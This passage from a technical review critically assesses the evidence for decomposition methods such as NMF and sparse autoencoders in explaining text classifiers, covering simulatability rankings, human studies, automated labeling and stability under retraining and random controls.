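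Each prompt used 40 texts, 20 for learning and 20 for evaluation. Varying the text samples, prompts, ways of describing components and number of components produced 24,560 settings according to the main text, but 23,360 according to an appendix.

Each method could have between 3 and 500 components, and the best number for each method and dataset was chosen using separate texts. Large numbers often did best, but the simulator's prompt included only components that accounted for more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. Since the shares for a class add up to 100%, fewer than 20 components can pass the threshold for any one class, however many the method has. The good results with large numbers therefore don't necessarily contradict the view that a classifier needs only ten or twenty. The threshold also keeps the simulator's list short, whereas users of SAEfarer have to search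 a long one. But if a class depends a little on each of 200 features, the explanation may leave out most of what matters.

Accuracies from different settings aren't comparable, because guessing one of ten occupations is harder than guessing one of two sentiments. Poché and colleagues therefore used Copeland's method, a rule for counting votes. Between two methods, each setting counts as a vote for the one with the higher accuracy, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A method beats another if it wins at least 50% of the settings they share. Its rank depends on how many methods it beats.

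| Model version | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT with ReLU | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 with ReLU | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

NMF's first place comes from only two of the five model versions, because it can't run on the others, and raw neurons did better on one of those two. The added ReLU also seems to have helped the neurons. Explanations made of raw neurons ranked below giving no explanation on the ordinary versions of DistilBERT and T5, but ranked first and second on the versions with a ReLU. Some of factorization's apparent advantage may therefore come from changing the model so that its activations can't be negative.

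The SAE's rank may be too low. Poché and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty and periodic resets of dead features, and found the resets very sensitive to the settings. They used none of the later improvements, such as TopK, and say their results probably underestimate SAEs. They recommend NMF where activations are non-negative, SAEs elsewhere, and ICA as the simplest method to apply.

The ranking of methods was fairly stable when Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. NMF again came first, and PCA and SVD stayed below raw neurons, SAEs and ICA. This test covered only the two datasets with more than two classes and the two model versions with a ReLU, so it gives little evidence about the models on which NMF can't run.

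This kind of ranking doesn't show how much the methods differ. A method that wins 60% of the settings by one point ranks the same as one that wins all of them by thirty points. Poché and colleagues also tested the average differences and found most of them statistically significant, but with thousands of settings even a tiny difference can be significant.

### Accurate components and simple ones

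Poché and colleagues ranked the decompositions by simulatability and compared this ranking with those from eleven other measures. Four measure faithfulness: the reconstruction error of the activations, two measures of how much the outputs change when the classifier runs on the reconstruction, and the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. The other seven measure complexity, such as how many components are active on a text and how similar the directions are. Simulatability tended to be higher for more faithful methods and lower for more complex ones. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulatability measures a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity.

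SVD came last despite its low reconstruction error, so faithfulness alone isn't enough. Its components pack as much information as possible into few directions, so one component may combine material from several classes. Poché and colleagues think NMF and SAEs do well because their scores are non-negative and few components are active at once. The correlations can't confirm this, because they are based on only a handful of methods, which also differ in other ways.

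### Word lists against written descriptions

A simulator can't use a direction itself, so its success also depends on how the prompt describes the components. Poché and colleagues compared two kinds of description. The first lists the five words that activate the component most, plus the five that activate it least if the component can be negative. The second labels the component with a concept. OpenAI's o1 model proposed concepts that might matter for the task and wrote example sentences for each, and each component got the label of the concept whose sentences activated it most.

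The word lists ranked first overall and on every dataset. The labels from o1 ranked second overall, although they did better than the word lists on the ordinary version of T5. On IMDB, the labels did worse than no explanation. One weakness of the labeling method is that o1 generates its concepts without access to the components, so a component that responds to a news agency tag would get the nearest concept even if none was about news agencies.

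In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues wrote that having a language model describe each component from the texts that activate it was promising but too expensive. In the follow-up, they tested descriptions written by a language model. The word lists scored higher than these descriptions with five of the six kinds of prompt that contain components, and the difference on the sixth wasn't significant.

This result is useful for anyone who wants a description that is easy to produce, but it may not apply to human readers. A language model can read "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified, registry" as easily as a sentence, whereas a person may prefer a phrase such as "dental qualifications", even though it omits details from the list.

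### Simulators that already know the task

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues found no reliable difference between prompts with explanations and prompts without them when the prompt gave the real class names. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself. Explanations helped clearly only when the prompt replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

In the follow-up, Poché and colleagues used one existing classifier for each of six datasets, including AG News and GoEmotions, a set of comments labeled with fine-grained emotions. On GoEmotions and the biographies, they tested groups of three classes that the classifier tends to confuse. They used semi-NMF instead of NMF because the activations could be negative. Their main simulator was Qwen-3.5-9B, and they repeated part of the study with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. They grouped 50 samples of texts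 into fives, so each score covered 100 predictions instead of 20.

The methods ranked in broadly the same order as in *ConSim*. With the original style of prompt, the SAE came first, followed by ICA and semi-NMF. All three did better than no explanation, while PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. With a revised prompt that asked for one prediction at a time, semi-NMF moved ahead of ICA.

The differences were small, however. When the class names were visible, the SAE beat each of the other methods in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but its average lead was only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, or roughly one more correct prediction per 55 to 75 texts. Among the other methods, only ICA's lead over SVD was statistically significant.

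SAE components generally raised accuracy by one to three points over no explanation when the simulator was Qwen, Gemma or Phi. Explanations lowered accuracy with Llama, which Poché and colleagues suggest may be a less capable simulator. Other kinds of explanation did no better. Highlighting influential words gave a significant gain only with Qwen, and written justifications gave no significant gain with any simulator.

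The simulators had good scores before they saw any explanation. In the barest prompt, they got only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behavior, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To see why this is surprising, let c be the share of correctly classified texts on which the simulator matches the classifier, and e the share of errors it matches. Half of the test texts are errors, so

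score = ½c + ½e

A simulator that always gives the true label has c = 1 and e = 0, and scores 0.5. Since c can't exceed 1, a simulator that scores 0.7 must have e of at least 0.4, which means giving the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even though it was never shown one. If it matched only 90% of the classifier's correct labels, it would have to match half of the errors.

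Poché and colleagues attribute these scores to the simulator's prior knowledge of the task. That knowledge could plausibly produce them when texts are ambiguous or mislabeled. Suppose a biography describes someone who operates on patients, but the dataset labels the person a physician. The classifier and the simulator might both answer "surgeon" because the text suggests it. The simulator would then get credit for predicting an error without knowing anything specific to this classifier.

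On IMDB, prior knowledge had the opposite effect on the score. Before seeing any examples, each simulator agreed with the true labels on more than 90% of the reviews. Across all prompts, the simulators agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from always giving the true label, so they learned almost nothing about the classifier's mistakes.

Explanations also left most individual answers unchanged. Any two kinds of prompt, even when one was the barest, led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of the texts. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered the score. Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the classes are hard to tell apart and the classifier has an F1 of only 0.541.

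### Two explanations with the same score

These results could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators did not use the information they were given. Poché and colleagues looked at a case where two explanations were very different, for a classifier that had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart.

| Class | Most important SVD component | Most important SAE feature |
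|---|---|---|
| Dentist | "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" (counts against) | "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" (counts for) |
| Physician | The same words (count for) | "Hematology/Oncology, hospital/clinic" (counts for) |
| Surgeon | None shown | "medicine/transfusion-free, hospital/clinic, medical-surgical" (counts for) |

The SAE's explanation looks much better, but the simulator's average score was 0.712 with both explanations. Poché and colleagues take this as a sign that equally uninformative descriptions are not the only reason the differences between methods are small.

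The example also shows that the more sensible explanation isn't necessarily more useful. Any capable language model already associates dentists with teeth, so the SAE's description adds little to the class name. SVD's description is odd, but it could contain information specific to this classifier. If academic titles do push the classifier from "dentist" toward "physician", a simulator could use that to predict that the classifier will mislabel a dentist who teaches at a university. The equal scores suggest that this information didn't help the simulator or that it was wrong. Removing the SVD component and checking which labels change would help distinguish these possibilities.

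Poché and colleagues found that explanations change few of the simulators' predictions when the class names are visible and the task is easy. They do not claim that simulators never use explanations.

### Why hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem

Replacing "dentist" with "Class_0" should stop the simulator from classifying the texts by itself. Without examples or explanations, it has no way to match the numbers to occupations and can only guess. But if the explanation associates Class_0 with "teeth", the simulator can infer that Class_0 means "dentist" and classify the texts as it would with the original labels.

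Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline that treats each class as its own component, so its explanation for a text labeled "surgeon" is "surgeon". When the class names were visible, this explanation was redundant, and the baseline scored only 0.2 points more than no explanation. When numbers replaced the names, the explanation revealed what the numbers stood for, and the baseline scored highest. It led the SAE by 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8 points, and won 55% to 88% of its comparisons with the other methods. Part of the 13.8 points comes from prompts without examples, where a simulator with no explanation has no basis for its predictions.

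This baseline gives a reader the classifier's answer, such as "surgeon", but doesn't describe how the classifier decides. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words can also reveal the answer.

NMF's word lists for the occupation classifier in *ConSim* suggest that its components benefited in this way. Nine of the ten class names appear in the lists, including "nurse", "dentist", "journalist" and "psychologist". The exception is "physician", but one list contains "doctors" and "healthcare". If numbers replaced the class names, a reader could use these lists to work out which occupation each number stood for.

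The components could still be accurate. Poché and colleagues split the models so close to the output that a faithful decomposition may well return something close to the classes. But the test can't distinguish a method that found the classes in the activations from one that copied the list of labels.

### What remains of the ranking

The best-supported result is that PCA and SVD rank low, since both studies put them near the bottom with different classifiers and simulators. The evidence that NMF beats SAEs is much weaker. In the follow-up, the SAE ranked above semi-NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative directions, so it lacks the constraint that advocates of NMF value most, and its lower rank doesn't directly contradict NMF's lead. But the follow-up gives no reason to prefer factorization for classifiers whose activations can be negative.

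The gap between the leading methods and no explanation is also hard to interpret, because it was large mainly when the class names were hidden and explanations that identify the classes are most useful. The 2025 ranking may therefore show which components help a language model work out what the classes are. The evidence that any of them helps it predict one classifier's quirks, such as a tendency to label stories carrying a news agency's tag as "World", is a difference of only a few percentage points.

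Poché and colleagues recommend several changes for future tests:

- Use more errors than correct predictions. If 80% of the test texts are errors, always giving the true label scores only 0.2.
- Include a baseline that reveals the labels, such as the one that treats classes as components.
- Use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Test enough samples for stable estimates, and report the size of each difference as well as its significance.
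- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge.

Following the first recommendation makes the test less informative about the classifier's ordinary decisions, because most of the test examples are errors. The follow-up was limited to simulators that had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning step, so larger models or models that reason first might make better use of an explanation. The simulators had also almost certainly seen the tasks, or enough related text to solve them, during training.

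### Tests with people

People can also use background knowledge, such as what dentists do, to predict a classifier's output, but they can't have memorized a benchmark, and most explanations are meant for them. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 people to predict the output of text classifiers on 20 beer reviews and 20 AG News articles. COCKATIEL (the NMF method of Jourdan and colleagues) and ConceptSHAP explained a RoBERTa classifier, while ProtoTEx and ECO-Concept (the paper's own method) are classifiers with built-in explanations.

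| Explanation | Correct predictions, beer reviews | Correct predictions, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL (NMF) | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

NMF components raised participants' accuracy by about 16 points on beer reviews and 12 on news, far more than in the follow-up to *ConSim*. But while making their predictions, participants could see how much each component contributed to the classes, so they could often have read the answer from the display, as with the contributions in sentence 3. They had also already answered each question without an explanation, so the second attempt gave them another chance to think about the text.

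Sun and colleagues also chose texts on which the classifiers were 80% to 90% accurate, so a person who always gave the true label would have predicted the classifier's output correctly at least 80% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the explanations taught people anything about the classifiers' mistakes.

The comparison between COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP is more informative, because both explained the same kind of classifier and both could reveal the answer. Three people answered each question, and the percentages match 58 correct answers out of 60 for COCKATIEL and 50 for ConceptSHAP on beer reviews, and 50 and 47 on news. The difference on news is too small to mean much. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is even smaller, one answer on beer reviews and two on news. On beer reviews, people were right more often with COCKATIEL than without any explanation, but they were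 less confident.

In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked 42 people to find the odd one out among four highlighted examples, three of which expressed the same component. Across seven datasets, people chose correctly 63% to 85% of the time for COCKATIEL and 43% to 85% for ConceptSHAP, compared with 25% for guessing. These human judgments support the coherence of NMF components without relying on a sentence encoder, but the test didn't involve the classifier's predictions.

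On IMDB, people identified 83% of the intruders among COCKATIEL's components, but a language model found a clear shared meaning in only 35% of those components. Spotting a mismatch is easier than describing what the other examples have in common, but the gap is still a reason to check language models' conclusions against people's judgments before relying on them.

Researchers have run larger studies with images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) had 125 participants recognize concepts in images and predict a model's output from explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or from example images. Repeating this study with text would address the dispute between advocates of NMF and SAEs more directly than *ConSim* did, since participants would experience how hard it is to use a list of 32 components.

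People gained little from explanations of text classifiers when researchers withheld the explanations during evaluation. Arora and colleagues report that Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation in 2020 and that none clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output. Participants said they had trouble remembering during the test what they had learned earlier. Arora and colleagues therefore gave people one test review after every two training reviews. They also let participants edit the training reviews and see how the edits changed the classifier's output and the explanation.

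Participants predicted whether a BERT classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at detecting fake reviews, so they can't predict the classifier well just by judging the reviews themselves. After each prediction, participants tried to edit the review so that the classifier changed its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. The explanations highlighted influential words. Two groups got highlights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these also got a list of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class.

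| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Labels changed by editing in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the predictions. But people who had seen the word list changed the classifier's label two and a half times as often as those who had seen no explanation, even though they could no longer see the list during the test. They had learned something about the classifier that the prediction test didn't detect. A person may know that mentioning a family makes the classifier more likely to label a review fake, but be unable to weigh that against everything else in the review.

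Arora and colleagues tested words, not components, so their study doesn't show that NMF or an SAE would help similarly. But their word list resembles the global explanations in *ConSim*, which also show what counts for each class. Giving participants components instead of words would test whether they learn how to change the classifier's decisions. In that test, an explanation that only named the classes would help little.

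## Whether components and their labels survive controls and retraining

Readers rely on a component's label to understand it, but a label such as "dental qualifications" may fit only the texts that activate the component most strongly. The component itself may also disappear when researchers retrain the decomposition. Researchers check for these problems by repeating the procedure on networks with random weights and by training the same decomposition from different starting points.

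### How a component gets its label

An SAE has too many features to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, mark the activating words and ask the model what the texts have in common. EleutherAI, a research group, found that these labels resemble ones written by people. It estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

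Researchers have several ways to score the result:

- **Simulation.** As in the work of Cunningham and colleagues, a second language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates on each word.
- **Detection.** The second model reads whole texts and decides which of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The second model sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marks are on the words that activate the feature.
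- **Intruder test.** A reader picks out the one text that doesn't activate the feature, as in the test by Sun and colleagues.

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all need a label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that such scores do not separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the feature. The intruder test and ConceptSim avoid this problem, but neither shows whether a particular label is right.

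A label based only on the strongest activations can be misleading. Suppose a feature responds to praise of anyone who worked on a film, and is active on 100 of 1,000 film reviews. Of those 100, 40 praise the acting and 60 praise the director or the composer. Ten other reviews praise the acting in words that don't activate the feature. The ten strongest activations all come from reviews that praise the acting, so the language model labels the feature "praise of the acting".

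A perfect reader given this label would pick 50 reviews, of which 40 activate the feature. Precision is therefore 80%, but recall is only 40%, because the reader misses the other 60 reviews that activate it. The scores depend on which reviews are in the test (the first two rows are averages over random draws):

| Test reviews | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 strongest and 10 inactive | 99% | 100% | 99% |
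| 50 active at any strength and 50 inactive | 97% | 40% | 69% |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 93% |

The mistake doesn't show up in a test on the strongest activations. It barely affects accuracy on all 1,000 reviews, because most reviews don't activate the feature and the reader is right about almost all of those. The balanced test in the middle row shows the low recall but overstates precision, because it includes few of the inactive reviews that fit the label.

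*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a balanced test of this kind, with 50 sequences that activate each feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't. Such a test can greatly overstate a label's precision when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on one text in a thousand, and its label fits all of those texts but also 2% of the others. The label has 99% accuracy on a balanced test, but across all texts, fewer than one in twenty of those that fit the label activate the feature.

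### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether labels can score well when the network has learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomized the rest, and in a third they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

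Researchers trained SAEs on trained and randomized versions of each model, sampled 100 features per SAE, and used Llama 3.1 to write and test the labels. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control with random token vectors stayed close to chance. On the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one.

A random network can produce such features because words already follow a pattern when they enter it. Each text contains only a few of the many possible words, and each word starts with the same vector every time. If an activation is u₁w₁ + u₂w₂, multiplying it by a random table R gives

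u₁(Rw₁) + u₂(Rw₂)

An SAE can still find a feature for each word because the scores haven't changed with the directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial examples that random layers can make their input sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

Labels for an untrained network's features can be correct. One feature was active on the word "papers", and its label said so. Others had poor labels. For example, a feature active on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", was labeled as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. But even a perfect label for the "papers" feature describes the input, not anything the network learned. Similarly, an SAE on an untrained sentiment classifier could have an accurately labeled feature for the word "awful" before the classifier had learned that "awful" indicates a negative review.

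Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and randomized models that the fuzzing scores did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomized models, most features depended on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate labels.

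This supports the main reply to the paper. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argues that single-token features are the easiest to label, which would explain the high scores. Another blames how researchers evaluate SAEs and would "strongly bet" that features of random networks are much worse. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this, and say only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They also note that Bricken and colleagues had already tried the control in 2023 on a one-layer transformer, where label scores did separate the trained network from the random one.

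Other measures can distinguish trained models from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports a geometric property of SAEs that was present in a trained model at all ten of the layers compared and nearly absent in a random copy, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE's training instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each feature activates and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

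They compared the restricted SAEs with ordinary ones, mainly on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In the headline results, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. With probes that use a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing, where an edit might change a model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

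These numbers make the restricted SAEs sound more random than they are. A cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom. If r is a random starting direction and t is the direction of a concept at right angles to it, the SAE can move r to

0.8r + 0.6t

This vector has length 1, a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, and a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The reconstruction captured 58% of the activations' variance, down from 85%, compared with 79% when the directions could move slightly.

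Fixing the decoder is also a weak test of labels, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. The SAE with a fixed encoder is a better control for labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is still a substantial share for features with random encoder weights, which suggests that researchers shouldn't treat a few well-labeled features as evidence that an SAE has worked.

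The probing result is more relevant to text classification, since the tests included the sentiment of product reviews and the topics of news stories. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The three-point gap is also below Chanin's 3.5-point threshold for single runs of this kind of test, so it is weak evidence that training the directions makes no difference.

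Harder tests do show a difference. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the gap grows to between 3.0% and 7.9% of the trained SAE's score when the probe uses five features. An SAE with fixed random directions was also much worse at controlling which name a language model supplies in sentences where one person gives something to another.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a random one of the same width on matching tasks. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On biomedical tasks, the trained encoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher. Both encoders had a similar number of active features on average, but the random encoder's features were spread less evenly across the inputs, which may explain some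 of the gap. SAE features also did better than random ones in *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts clinical-trial results.

Comparing features with concepts that people have annotated may be a better check than automatic labels. On two sets of images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that its annotation-based measures separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, while the untrained SAE scored higher on another measure. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not of SAEs themselves.

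### Training the same SAE again

An SAE starts from random weights, and different starts may lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

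For SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even a shared feature may point in a somewhat different direction, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

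Features shared by both SAEs had better labels on average, but a feature with a good label could still be missing from the second SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The feature matched to it in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

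In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. These figures don't contradict the lower ones above, because the study matched features only by decoder direction and its SAEs had half as many features as the smaller ones above. Requiring the encoder to match as well is a stricter test, as the definitions in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) show.

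The features that did not reappear were less frequent and more superficial. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing a set of stable features also damaged the language model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 as a control, few features were stable across retraining, but labels could still score well on detection. A researcher could therefore use retraining to identify features that have convincing labels but reflect little of what the network learned.

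SAEs can learn different features from the same information, because two sets of features can reconstruct the same activations. For example, a pair of directions can be replaced by their sum and difference. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which 80 true directions were spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a related explanation for concepts that vary continuously. One SAE might divide degrees of approval into "good" and "excellent", while another might divide the range elsewhere.

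The SAE's design also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in an SAE with an L1 penalty, and almost none were unstable. But it captured 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Training on more data improves stability, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The amount of training data matters most when the dataset is small. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict criterion, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens matched those of the larger run, and 29% of those learned from 50 million did. Reconstruction and single-feature probing results changed little, however, and label scores didn't rise steadily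 with more data. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained on the usual measures even though many of its features would change with more data.

Even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't show which features are right. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested captured 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction error.

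### Why NMF can also give different answers

NMF has the same problem on a smaller scale. As in the earlier example, suppose w₁ = (2, 0, 1) represents praise of the acting and w₂ = (0, 2, 1) represents complaints about the plot. This time, every review mixes the two. Review 1 has the activation 2w₁ + w₂ = (4, 2, 3), and review 2 has w₁ + 2w₂ = (2, 4, 3).

| | Directions | Scores, review 1 | Scores, review 2 |
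|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Solution B | (4, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both solutions are exact and contain no negative numbers. Solution A separates praise from complaints, while solution B makes each review its own component. Many solutions between them fit equally well. Reviews that contain only one component, like two of the sentences in the earlier example, would rule out solution B.

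NMF's solution depends on its starting values, so researchers can avoid variation between runs by always using the same ones. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) describes a way to choose starting values using SVD. On Reuters news stories, the resulting components group words such as "wheat", "grain" and "corn" even before NMF runs.

*Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) compared repeated runs of NMF on word counts. Starting from an SVD and combining many factorizations of different subsets of the documents each gave the same topics every time on most datasets. Combining 100 runs with random starts still left some variation on the larger collections. But a fixed start only makes the result repeatable. In the example above, NMF would always reach the same solution, without showing that the other was wrong.

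PCA and SVD don't depend on a random start, and their directions are unique apart from sign as long as no two capture the same variance. But those directions aren't necessarily meaningful. For the three sentences in the original NMF example, with activations (4, 0, 2), (0, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 3), SVD always gives directions proportional to (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). These are proportional to the sum and difference of w₁ and w₂, so neither represents praise or complaints alone.

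A logistic-regression probe with a penalty on the squared weights has only one best solution, so a new seed shouldn't change it once training has converged. Its direction can still depend on which labeled examples are used, as Nejadgholi and colleagues found. This variation is arguably easier to investigate, because the researcher chose the examples and can inspect them.

### Split and absorbed features

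A feature can also be stable and still miss many texts that its label should cover. In a larger SAE, a single feature for sports may split into features for basketball, football and tennis. Each can be accurate, but none represents sports as a whole. Absorption is harder to notice, because a general feature seems to cover a concept but stays inactive in specific cases that another feature represents instead. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with L, which might not activate on "lion" because that word has its own feature.

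Suppose g is the direction for praise in general, and s is the direction for whatever distinguishes praise of the acting from other praise. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. A review that praises the music has the activation g, and one that praises the acting has g + s. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features for the review that praises the acting, each with a score of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

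The SAE can reduce the penalty by building some of the general praise into the specific feature. With δ as the amount it moves,

g + s = (1 − δ)g + (s + δg)

The reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1. Since the SAE keeps its directions at length 1, the penalty becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The sparsity loss falls from 2 with no absorption (δ = 0) to about 1.41 with full absorption (δ = 1), when the feature for praise is inactive on every review that praises the acting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one concept is a special case of another, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss without worsening reconstruction. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors absorption, because it frees a place for another active feature.

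In a sentiment classifier, absorption can distort both the label and the test of causal influence. The texts that activate the general feature most strongly all contain praise, so the label "praise" looks right, but its recall is low. Removing the feature changes nothing on reviews that praise the acting, even if the classifier relies on general praise in all of them. NMF's usual objective doesn't favor absorption, because it doesn't reward sparsity, but it doesn't prevent absorption, because a factorization with directions g and g + s can fit just as well.

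More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption in SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

### The number of components and the layer

Changing the number of components in NMF or an SAE can replace the whole explanation, whereas SVD keeps its existing components when more are added. With one component, NMF summarizes the three sentences above with the direction (1, 1, 1), an even mixture of praise and complaints. With two components, NMF replaces this direction with w₁ and w₂, while SVD keeps (1, 1, 1) and adds (1, −1, 0).

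SAE results also became less repeatable with more features. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features common to different runs fell as they increased either the total number of features or the number active at once. A larger set of features can still represent narrower concepts, as advocates of SAEs argue.

The choice of layer has less consistent effects. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between SAEs was lower in the early and last layers than in the middle ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features generally became more stable with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but not in some Pythia models. The meaning of components also changes with depth. Heap and colleagues found that early features in their trained models often depended on single tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that most late components in their BERT classifiers corresponded to a single class. An early component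 in a news classifier might therefore respond to the word "profits", and a late one to any text the classifier labels "Business".

None of the SAE experiments on random networks, random directions, retraining or absorption described here decomposed a fine-tuned text classifier. Nearly all used general language models, including the sentiment and news tests of Korznikov and colleagues, and the NMF results came from word counts. SAEs trained on classifiers could do better or worse on these tests. Le Bail and colleagues allow only ten active features per text and keep a subset of 20, which should make their features more stable. But they train on at most 120,000 distinct activations, far fewer than the 5 million with which Ghosh and colleagues recovered only 2% of their reference features.

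Le Bail and colleagues also used a single seed, so it is unclear whether the feature they linked to the tag "(AFP) AFP" would reappear with another. Training ClassifSAE with several seeds would test this.
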